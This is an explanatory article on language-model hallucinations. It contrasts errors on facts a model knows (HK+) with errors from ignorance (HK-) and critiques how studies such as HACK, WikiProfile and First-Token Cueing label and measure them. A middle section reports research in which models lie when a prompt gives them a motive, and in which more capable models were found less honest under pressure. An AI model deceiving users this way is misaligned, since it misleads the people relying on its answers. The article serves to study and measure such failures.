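# Hallucinations despite knowledge and hallucinations from ignorance in language models

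## Two ways for a language model to be wrong about a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anything the model can state about the world without looking it up depends on these parameters. A *hallucination*, as the term is used here, is a factually wrong answer that a model gives as if it were true. A model may hallucinate because it never learned the fact, or it may hallucinate even though it can give the right answer when asked in another way.

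In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give an example of an error on a known fact. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland. When the prompt began with a few ordinary example questions, the model correctly answered "Polar bear". They then replaced that opening with an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" and one correctly answered question about the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The model's answer changed to "Arctic fox", although nothing in the new opening concerned Greenland.

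In an experiment in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), Gemma 2 2B IT, a small chat model from Google, gave Leo Barnhorst's birthplace as Berlin, Germany. Barnhorst was an American professional basketball player of the early 1950s who came from Indianapolis. The paper classes him as unknown to the model, which means that the model got his birthplace, birth date and teams all wrong. In this case, there is no sign that the right city was ever available to the model.

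### How a model arrives at an answer

A model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer each time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the probabilities for the next token are 0.6 for "Polar", 0.3 for "Arctic" and 0.1 for "Musk". Greedy decoding gives "Polar" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "Arctic" in about three draws out of ten. At temperature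 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so sampling gives "Arctic" in about one draw out of five.

Simhi and colleagues obtained their Greenland answers by greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. The new opening changed the probabilities enough to make "Arctic fox" the most likely answer.

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, often a few dozen, to produce its final probabilities. At each layer, it holds a *hidden state* for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Researchers read these hidden states with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on the hidden states of answers they have already checked for correctness. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers and flag the answer if the sum passes a threshold. A successful probe shows that the hidden states carry information about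 correctness, but not that the model uses it.

The usual score for a probe or any other error detector is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC averages over all the wrong answers in the pool, a detector can score well overall while failing on one kind of error. If a detector reaches 0.9 on errors from ignorance and 0.5 on errors about known facts, and ignorance accounts for four fifths of the errors, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, even though it does no better than guessing on the other fifth.

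Nearly all the evidence on the two kinds of error comes from *closed-book question answering*, in which the model must answer a short factual question from its parameters, without documents or search. In open-book question answering, the prompt includes a text that contains the answer.

### Knowledge-present and knowledge-absent hallucinations

The standard labels, HK+ and HK−, come from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). H stands for hallucination, K for knowledge, and the sign shows whether the model has the knowledge.

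- A *knowledge-present hallucination* (HK+) is a wrong answer to a question whose right answer the model has shown, by a stated test, that it holds.
- A *knowledge-absent hallucination* (HK-) is a wrong answer to a question whose right answer the model never gives under the test.

"Arctic fox" is an HK+ error because Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in all six attempts of a preliminary test. "Berlin" is an HK- error if one accepts the rule that Ferrando and colleagues use, although their rule classifies people and the definition above classifies questions. They acknowledge that the rule will mislabel some cases, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of someone it has no facts about, or miss the attributes they check while knowing others.

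These definitions include the phrase "by a stated test" because nobody can yet look up a fact in a model's parameters as one would in a file. "The model knows that p" is therefore shorthand for "the model passed a particular test on p". Passing is better evidence of knowledge than failing is of ignorance. A right answer to a prompt that contains no hints shows, unless it was a lucky guess, that the model can produce the fact. But however many wrong answers the model gives, a prompt nobody has tried might still get the right one.

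Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make this point formally for their own version of the distinction. They call an error a *semantic illusion* if any equivalent prompt, instruction or decoding setting recovers the right answer. The name comes from the psychology of people who reply "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If nothing recovers the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a *confabulation*. Adding more test prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. HK- labels likewise stay provisional however long the testing continues. The two vocabularies don't match exactly, because an error on a question the model gets right once in thirty tries can be a semantic illusion, even though the model would fail a test that requires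 a right answer every time.

Accuracy scores cannot separate the two kinds of error. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model scores zero on this question whether it has no information about the gig or has encoded the fact and fails to recall it. An *encoded fact* is one that the model can complete in a context like that of its training text. If the gig is an encoded fact, the same model might name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played.

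A little arithmetic shows how much the score leaves out. Let k be the share of questions whose answers a model holds, and e the share of those questions that it gets wrong all the same. If it gets every other question wrong, its accuracy is

A = k(1 − e).

An accuracy of 60% fits k = 0.6 and e = 0, a model that doesn't know 40% of the material and never errs on the rest. It also fits k = 0.8 and e = 0.25, a model that knows 80% of the material but gets a quarter of that wrong, and k = 1 and e = 0.4, a model that knows all the material but gets 40% of it wrong. Accuracy alone can't determine both k and e, so finding them also requires a test of what the model knows.

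Simhi and colleagues argue that a model should consult an outside source or decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge. When it has the knowledge but still answers wrongly (an HK+ error), intervening in its computation may produce the right answer. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues argue that developers should address missing knowledge with larger models or broader training data, and failures to recall with changes after the main training run.

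Researchers tend to think the difference matters but not to measure it. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that most report a single error rate. Of the 91 papers, about 15% concluded that the model needed external knowledge, and most of those (11% of the 91) had not checked whether the error went away under another phrasing, instruction or decoding setting. Yet when they surveyed 24 first authors, 19 ranked the availability of knowledge as the most important dimension of hallucination.

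### Where the distinction comes from

An early version appears in Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who wanted standards for what AI systems may assert. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

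A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, so a system that states a falsehood either does not believe what it states, or believes something false, or both.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues relate HK+ errors to this scheme and call them "dishonest" hallucinations, using the quotation marks themselves. The term fits rather loosely. Read literally, the definition makes a system dishonest whenever it states something it does not believe, and a model with no information about Barnhorst presumably has no belief about his birthplace, so its answer "Berlin" is dishonest too. HK+ errors differ because the model can produce the right answer, a condition the 2021 definitions do not include.

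Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They preferred standards of truthfulness partly because checking them only requires comparing a statement with the world.

One way around the difficulty is to test the model's outputs. In April 2024, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, sampled five answers to each question and counted how many were right. They took zero right answers as a sign that the model does not know the answer, one to three as a sign that it considers the right answer among others without clearly preferring it, and four or five as a sign that it knows the answer.

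They were studying *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs to change its output. A steering vector adds no new facts, so they argued that if the model does not know the answer, only outside knowledge or further training can prevent the error. If its answers are inconsistent, steering might work but seems unlikely to, and the model could decline to answer instead. They therefore kept only the questions with four or five right answers for steering.

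Later in 2024, Simhi and colleagues introduced the HK+ and HK- labels, which kept the two ends of the scale and set the middle aside. They no longer filtered cases of ignorance out of the dataset, but treated them as one of two classes to compare. This made it possible to ask whether the same detectors and remedies work on both.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse with it

Early work on machine translation used "hallucination" to mean a translation unrelated to its source text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). For summarization, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) later separated *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from *extrinsic* ones, which add material that the document lacks. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example of the intrinsic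 kind, in which the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 but the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination in this sense may be true, but it cannot be verified from the source.

This older distinction classifies an output by comparing it with a supplied text, whereas HK+ and HK- depend on the knowledge stored in the model. Closed-book question answering has no supplied text to contradict, so the older distinction puts "Arctic fox" and "Berlin" in the same category, extrinsic.

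An answer can also be true but unfaithful to the text the model was given. In the open-book half of the April 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues, a hallucination is any answer that departs from the passage in the prompt. One passage gives the total number of human chromosomes as 2. A model that reads this and answers 46, the correct number, has hallucinated by that definition.

Later papers have adapted the terms to language models. *HalluLens* (2025) redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. This covers both facts the model absorbed and then got wrong and facts it never absorbed, although it sounds closer to a distinction about knowledge. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) equates extrinsic hallucination with a knowledge gap but also includes a model's failure to retrieve "knowledge it ostensibly possesses", thus combining the two cases that HK- and HK+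 separate.

An HK+ error can also be mistaken for a lie, since the model has the truth available and outputs something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the receiver believe it. They ask the model neutral questions to find its belief, then compare that belief with what the model states under a prompt that gives it a reason to deceive.

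By the comparison alone, "Arctic fox" in the Greenland case would count as a lie, with "polar bear" as B. But the intent is missing, because the prompt asked for the truth and contained no goal that a false answer would serve. Ren and colleagues build the motive into their scenarios and do not check for it separately, so their comparison identifies lies only where such a motive exists. "Arctic fox" also doesn't fit Evans and colleagues' definition of an AI "lie" as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines a lie as a false answer given when the model knows the truth and the prompt tells it to lie or rewards it for lying, as when it plays a salesperson who must make the sale no matter what. On that view, HK+ and HK- errors on plain questions are both hallucinations.

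Some evidence suggests that lying and factual error vary separately. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models available by early 2025 and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

An HK+ label, then, does not imply intent to deceive, and it does not show whether the model assessed its answer as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reserves "dishonesty" for stating what the system "believes" to be false, and uses "incompetence" for stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true. Honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what the system assesses as true. Llama-3.1-8B's six right answers under one prompt do not show how it assessed "Arctic fox" while generating it under another. It may have assessed the answer as false,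 as true, or not at all.

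## Sorting errors by repeated sampling and changed prompts

To sort wrong answers into HK+ and HK-, researchers need an automated test of knowledge that can run on tens of thousands of questions. Simhi and colleagues ask each question six times. If the model gets it right every time, they ask once more under a different prompt. They named the method WACK, for "Wrong Answer despite having Correct Knowledge". The name first appears in their April 2024 study, and the six-answer test first appears in their paper that introduced the HK+ and HK- labels. The 2025 successor, *HACK*, keeps that test and adds more natural prompts and several checks.

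### The procedure

The questions come from two public collections, TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions, and Natural Questions, which contains queries that people typed into Google. Simhi and colleagues drew 30,000 questions at random from each, using only those with answers of at most five tokens. They also excluded questions from Natural Questions that had no listed answer or more than one. Their results cover 24,001 questions from TriviaQA and 22,886 from Natural Questions.

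They tested three base models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Base models have not been trained as chat assistants, so the prompt has to show them what sort of text to continue. It opens with three easy questions and their right answers (the capital of France, for example) and ends with the test question and the word "answer". The model then produces one answer by greedy decoding and five by sampling at temperature 0.5, each at most five tokens long. A program checks whether each output contains the *gold answer*, the one listed in the dataset, so "A bird" passes when the gold answer is "Bird".

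If none of the six outputs contains the gold answer, the researchers label the question HK-. If one to five contain it, they drop the question. If all six contain it, they count the model as knowing the answer and ask the question again with a different opening to the prompt, taking a single greedy answer. They label the question "factually correct" if the gold answer appears again and HK+ if it does not.

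One TriviaQA question asks which ocean the Java Trench is part of. After three ordinary examples, Mistral-7B answered "Indian Ocean" in all six attempts, so it passed the knowledge test. Simhi and colleagues then replaced the three examples with an instruction to generate replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision" and one example, which gives the number of continents as 7. The model then answered "Pacific Ocean", so the question was classified as HK+. If the model had answered "Pacific Ocean" in all six of the first attempts, the question would have been classified as HK- and not tested with the second prompt.

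The knowledge test divides the questions as follows:

| Model | Dataset | Known (6 of 6) | Middle (1–5) | HK- (0 of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
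| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

The share of questions a model knows the answer to depends much more on the dataset than on the model. All three models know the answers to about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

### The changed prompts

Simhi and colleagues used five families of changed prompts, ordered roughly from mild to strong. The *Realistic* prompts imitate ordinary requests ("Could you help me with some tricky question?") or instructions a developer might write, such as telling the model to rely on verifiable facts and not to speculate. The *Truthful* prompts are ten paraphrases of an instruction to be factual, including those used in the Greenland and Java Trench examples. The ten *Persona* prompts ask for help in different voices, such as those of a jittery grandmother, a bartender and an Australian.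 None of these prompts contains false information.

*Alice-Bob* puts some pressure on the model with a short story about two students taking a hard general knowledge test. Alice, the smarter of the two, asks the questions, and Bob tries his best to answer them. In the story, most students get no more than three out of four, two out of four is enough to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. The text contains deliberate misspellings such as "acheive" and "guss".

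*Snowballing* is the strongest setting. It replaces the three correct examples of the knowledge test with false ones, such as that Jane Austen wrote *Romeo and Juliet* or that the Second World War ended in 1939. The name comes from earlier research in which models justified their wrong answers with further errors. Gemma-2-9B correctly named Bathsheba as Solomon's mother after true examples, but answered "Mary" after false ones.

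The ordering is not strict. On TriviaQA, Simhi and colleagues counted 842 HK+ errors by Llama-3.1-8B under Truthful prompts, 767 under Persona, 978 under Alice-Bob and 1,675 under Snowballing.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues left out Snowballing and added the Realistic prompts to test whether HK+ errors also occur without hostile or faulty input. The errors still occurred in all three models. To check that the prompts were natural, they searched logs of real chatbot conversations and found similar requests for help. They also had four graduate students rate prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very non-neutral). Five of the Realistic prompts averaged 2.56, compared with 3.60 for jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

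The difference is clear enough, but 2.56 is about halfway between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral" on the raters' scale. Some prompts in the full pool of 56 Realistic prompts are also not mild, including the Alice-Bob story, which contains typos.

### Why each model needs its own dataset

Many earlier studies of hallucination used the same dataset for every model. Each question came with its right answer and a plausible wrong one, often written by a language model. For example, one question asks which planet has a "great red spot", with Jupiter as the right answer and Saturn as the wrong one. A detector can learn from this pair what a false answer looks like, but the pair doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B would ever answer "Saturn", or whether it can also answer "Jupiter". HK+ and HK- labels require that information, so researchers have to repeat the whole procedure for each model.

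How much the labels differ between models is a matter of overlap. Simhi and colleagues measure it by the *Jaccard similarity* of two sets, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Comparing the sets of questions that two models know, *HACK* reports values of around 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. Combined with the counts behind the table above, these values imply that Gemma-2-9B fails the knowledge test on roughly 9% of the TriviaQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B knows, and on roughly 17% of those it knows from Natural Questions. Using Llama's list of known facts for Gemma would wrongly label these questions as known.

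HK+ errors overlap much less. On questions that both models know, *HACK* reports similarities between models of 0.09 to 0.16. These figures fit the ordinary Jaccard calculation, which almost certainly produced them. It divides the number of questions that are HK+ for both models by the number that are HK+ for at least one. The paper instead describes dividing by the number of questions that are not HK- for either model, but that cannot produce the TriviaQA figures. Under the prompts in *HACK*, no model errs on more than 6.4% of the TriviaQA questions it knows, so the errors that two models share can make up at most about 7% of the questions they both know, which is below the lowest reported figure of 0.09.

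The first version of the 2024 paper by Simhi and colleagues reported similarities of 0.8 to 0.95 for the same comparison, and the revised version reported 0.1 to 0.36. Counting a question as a match whenever both models still answer it correctly gives roughly the earlier figures.

If two equal-sized sets of errors have Jaccard similarity J, a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the errors in each set also appear in the other. For values of 0.09 to 0.16, that is 17% to 28% of the errors. So when one model makes an HK+ error on a question that both know, the other usually gets it right under the same kind of prompt. The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. If two models erred independently, each on 5% of the same questions, J would be about 0.03, and at 10% it would be about 0.05. Some questions seem easier for all of these models to get wrong.

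Within one model, different prompts produce more similar errors. *HACK* reports similarities of 0.29 to 0.47 for pairs of settings, so about 45% to 64% of the errors under one setting recur under the other. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found a similar range, 0.30 to 0.50, when they compared Alice-Bob with a childlike request for help with a school project. An HK+ label therefore describes a question, a model and a prompt together, and it may no longer hold if the model or the prompt changes.

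### How far to trust the labels

An exact-match check can mark a right answer wrong, for example by rejecting "Holland" when the gold answer is "Netherlands". During the knowledge test, such a mistake can move a known question into the middle group or into HK-. At the second stage, it counts a right answer as an HK+ error. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 randomly chosen hallucinations by hand and found one answer that was essentially right (2.5%), but a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

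Exact match worked less well in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which also tested instruction-tuned models. These models sometimes gave a synonym of the correct answer, or no answer. Simhi and colleagues therefore discarded any supposed error that contained a synonym of the correct answer, came within two letters of it, shared more than half of its word stems, or met one of a few similar criteria. This filter removed between 10% and 45% of the hallucinations. They describe it as very harsh, so it must have removed some real errors too. Even so, the one-in-forty result may not carry over from base models to chat models.

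The discarded middle is only 3% to 5% of all questions, but it is large relative to the HK+ class. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the middle contains 816 questions, almost as many as the 842 HK+ errors under Truthful prompts. On Natural Questions it is larger, with 1,109 questions against 835 errors. Not every question in the middle leads to a wrong answer in use, but the model can answer these questions correctly and often does not. Simhi and colleagues left them out because their test cannot distinguish errors that come from insufficient knowledge from errors that occur despite adequate knowledge in this range. Results about HK+ and HK- errors therefore apply only to the two ends of the scale.

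Even at the ends, six right answers out of six need not mean that the model strongly prefers the right answer. A temperature of 0.5 favours whatever is already most likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a single wrong answer 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the chance of the right answer rises to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

The greedy answer is also right, so the model passes the whole test with probability 0.94⁵, or about 0.74. If the two probabilities are swapped, the question ends up in HK- just as often, even though the model would answer correctly one time in five at temperature 1.

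Few questions seem to change label when the temperature or the number of samples changes, but removing the examples from the prompt makes a larger difference. Simhi and colleagues ran eight versions of the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, varying the temperature (up to 1.5), the number of samples, the length of the answers and the examples in the prompt. On average, two versions agreed on 92% to 94% of the labels, depending on the model. The version with no examples agreed with the others on only about 80%. If that figure holds for each of the other seven versions, those seven agreed with one another on roughly 96% to 98%.

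These checks measure consistency, as the researchers acknowledge, so they may mistake a consistent guess for knowledge. All six answers follow the same prompt, so they are six draws from one distribution, not six independent pieces of evidence. For example, a model that had never learned Greenland's national animal might still answer "polar bear" every time because it is an obvious guess for an Arctic country. With a different opening, it might prefer "Arctic fox", another obvious guess. The two answers would then look like an error on a known fact, although both were guesses and the first was correct only by luck. The same doubt applies to the Java Trench question, since Java borders the Indian Ocean and there are few oceans to choose from. Luck is a much less likely explanation when thousands of answers are possible, as with the birthplace of an obscure person. *HACK* does not separate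 these two kinds of question.

Six wrong answers also don't show that the model has learned nothing on the subject. Gemma-2-9B named Roy Keane as the longest-serving captain of Manchester United, where the gold answer is Bryan Robson. It may have been guessing, or it may have learned a mistake from its training text. Simhi and colleagues note that a confident HK- error may come from memorized misinformation. The gold answer can also be a popular misconception. The method then counts a model that repeats it six times as knowing the answer, and if a changed prompt leads the model to give the true answer, the method labels that an "HK+ error".

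Simhi and colleagues respond to doubts about the knowledge test mainly with a steering experiment. They expected steering to help mostly where the model already had the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and only 5% to 7% of HK- errors. This is good evidence that the labels separate groups that behave differently, but it does not rule out lucky guesses. A model that favours the right answer merely as a plausible guess would also need only a small push to return to it.

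It is unclear whether the changed prompt reveals an error that the model would make in ordinary use anyway or causes one that would not otherwise occur. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a seemingly trivial change to the prompt "causes" the wrong answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues list their use of induced errors as a main limitation, because naturally occurring hallucinations may have other triggers and properties.

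The Snowballing prompts surely cause errors, because after three false answers, a fourth is a reasonable continuation of the text. In the April 2024 version, Simhi and colleagues even replaced the label "answer" with "wrong answer" in these prompts, which is close to an instruction to answer wrongly. The Alice-Bob prompts are open to a similar objection, because in a plausible continuation of the story, Bob should get some questions wrong.

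This objection does not apply to the Truthful prompts, which do nothing to encourage errors. Yet on TriviaQA they produced 77% to 94% as many HK+ errors as the Alice-Bob setting, depending on the model. It is also unlikely that each prompt simply creates its own errors, because about half of the errors under one setting recur under another, even though these models err on only about one in twenty of the TriviaQA questions they know. Some known answers are evidently less stable than others, so quite different prompts cause errors on many of the same questions.

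The overlap could also come from the number of worked examples in the prompt. The knowledge test has three, whereas every changed prompt in *HACK* has one. If losing two examples is enough to change some answers, the same questions will turn up as HK+ errors whatever the new opening is. This is plausible, because removing all three examples changed about a fifth of the labels in the researchers' own check. A plain prompt with one example and no special opening would show how much of the effect comes from the examples alone, but *HACK* reports no such control. Without it, an HK+ label shows that a consistently right answer became wrong when the prompt changed, but not which part of the change was responsible.

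## Testing for facts that are stored but not recalled

The six-answer test used by Simhi and colleagues can miss knowledge because every attempt follows the same prompt. It can also miss knowledge when a model comes close to the right answer but never gives it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that right answers are often among a model's high-probability candidates, even when the answer it gives is wrong or "unsure".

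To test whether a model has stored a fact that it fails to recall, researchers give it help, such as the text in which the fact originally appeared, the first token of the answer, or the whole answer as one of many candidates. This can reveal knowledge that a plain question does not. But the help may also give the answer away, in which case passing the test shows only that the model can use a hint.

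### WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which they assumed was probably in any model's training data. Each fact links two entities, a subject that comes first in the text and an object that comes later. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says three former members of Friends Again formed it with bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money is the subject and Paterson is the object.

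Two of the ten questions for each fact test whether the model has encoded it. In one, the model receives the opening of the article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue the text. In the other, it receives the same passage with a question about the bassist's name in place of the unfinished sentence. Calderon and colleagues added this version because a chat model may continue a passage sensibly without mentioning the fact. The passages are typically about 100 words long.

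Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the object (who was the bassist?), and two reverse questions ask for the subject (which band did Paterson form with the three others?). Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions, which aren't used to decide whether a model encodes or knows a fact.

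Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, drawing eight responses to each question at temperature 1. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the responses. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and non-answers count towards neither. Let E be the set of two tasks that include the passage and Q the set of four questions that do not. Then

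the model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E;

the model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

The rules differ because Calderon and colleagues reason that one success in a helpful context is enough to show that the model has stored a fact, whereas a model that knows a fact should still answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. They found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, but nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions.

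The difference between the rules can itself make a fact look stored but hard to recall. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of a correct response on all six tasks, so the passage makes no difference. Its chance of getting at least five of eight responses right on a given task is about 0.594. It then passes at least one of the two encoding tasks with probability 1 − 0.406² ≈ 0.84, but passes all four knowledge questions with probability 0.594⁴ ≈ 0.12. The most likely label is "encoded but not known". This hardly affects facts that the model gets right 90% of the time, for which the chance of passing all four questions is about 0.98. Calderon and colleagues also tried other thresholds, up to 0.99, and their main findings held. The findings therefore don't seem to depend on the choice of 0.5, but changing the threshold doesn't remove the difference between requiring "at least one" pass and requiring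 "every" pass.

The models answered the knowledge questions both with and without *thinking*, which is text that a model generates to work towards an answer before giving it. They did the encoding tasks only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. The results sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
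|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

"Recall failure" has a narrower meaning in this table than elsewhere, where it covers any encoded fact that the model does not reliably give when asked, even if thinking would recover it. The table omits facts that a model knows without thinking but does not encode. These made up less than 0.5% of cases for every model, so the encoding tasks rarely miss a fact that the model can readily give.

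### What the models encode

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts in the benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash 97% and Gemini-3-Pro 98%. These models, which newer ones have since replaced, had encoded most of the facts they failed to give. Encoding failures were far more common in smaller models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, they fell from 85% of facts in the model with 1 billion parameters to 57% at 4 billion, 35% at 12 billion and 23% at 27 billion.

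Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models. Earlier research had mostly attributed poor performance on obscure facts to limits on what a model can store. Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models store these facts but have trouble recalling them.

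This conclusion depends partly on measuring the gaps in percentage points, because there is little room for a gap in encoding when nearly every fact is encoded. Encoding fails eleven times as often for rare facts as for popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), whereas recall fails 2.4 times as often (36.7% against 15.4%). Rarity therefore still has a strong effect on storage, but recall accounts for many more of the facts that Gemini-3-Pro fails to give directly. Out of 100 rare facts, it has not encoded about 6, and it has encoded but does not directly recall about 35.

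### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A passage from the original article is a strong hint. Calderon and colleagues chose objects that do not appear earlier in the passage, and they had Gemini-2.5-Pro reject any that a reader could guess. Their instructions list "South Africa" as a poor choice after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", but they rate "tennis player" as an excellent choice after text that introduces Liam Broady as a "British professional". A model that had never come across Broady could get this right fairly often, since only a few occupations commonly follow "British professional". These worked examples are not part of the benchmark, but they suggest that some guessable answers pass the filter.

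Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not make the task trivial. This is weaker evidence for the large models, because a model with more knowledge of Scottish bands or tennis can guess better from the same passage. Better guessing may therefore explain some of the fall in encoding failures from 85% to 23%. One could test this directly by giving the models similar passages about events after their training and counting how often they complete them correctly, but Calderon and colleagues rely on the filter instead.

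*LUMOS* (2026) makes the related objection that research on model knowledge in general rarely checks what the model saw in training. Outsiders cannot check this for GPT-5 and Gemini-3 because the training data are not public. The 95–98% figure probably includes some good guesses.

### First-Token Cueing

A much smaller hint is the first token of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, took the idea from research on people who cannot produce a word they know until they hear its first sound. Their method, First-Token Cueing, places the first token of the gold answer at the start of the model's response and lets the model continue by greedy decoding. If the answer is "Leonardo da Vinci" and its first token is "Leon", the model has to supply the rest.

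They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The English questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, another collection of real search queries. Their main results leave out questions with single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. On the remaining questions, the cue corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model. The share was above 40% in all but the three weakest models, and among the others it hardly changed with size.

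Llama-3.1 8B got 4,628 questions wrong without the cue. Adding the cue corrected 46% of these answers but made 5.5% of the previously correct answers wrong, which is about five corrections for each new error.

Sok and colleagues conclude that many errors occur because the model produces a wrong first token and the rest of the answer follows from it. They examined the most likely first tokens, which together held 95% of the probability. In 43% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, these included a token that could begin the right answer. They also supplied longer and longer pieces of the right answer until the model completed it correctly. The first token alone corrected more of Llama-3.1 8B's errors than all the longer pieces combined.

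### Whether the cue gives the answer away

Sok and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that a correct cue helps both models that have stored the fact and models that are guessing. For example, someone who does not know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still guess Paris on learning that its name starts with "P".

The researchers compared starting the response with the correct token to starting it with other text. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In the two Llama-3.1 models, they also tried the most probable wrong token among the model's own candidates. It lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the correct token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. The neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point. So the benefit doesn't come from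 just placing something at the start of the response. But these comparisons can't rule out that the model guessed the answer from the correct token, because only that token carries correct information about the answer.

Sok and colleagues also checked whether the cue simply gives answers away. If it did, they expected it to help most when its token began only one answer in the dataset, so they counted how many different answers began with each token. They considered questions where the right start was not among the two Llama models' likely candidates. Their baseline was the accuracy the model would reach if it always picked the best of its own candidates. The cue beat this baseline by about 8 points when its token was unique to one answer, by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers shared it, and by about 1 point when more than 20 did.

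This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question already excludes most of the answers in the dataset. Many answers begin with "P", but few of them are Olympic host cities. Other results suggest that the information in the cue matters. In every model, the gain was largest when the cue had four or more characters. On a multilingual benchmark, gains were among the smallest in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, even though the models did relatively well in Russian without a cue.

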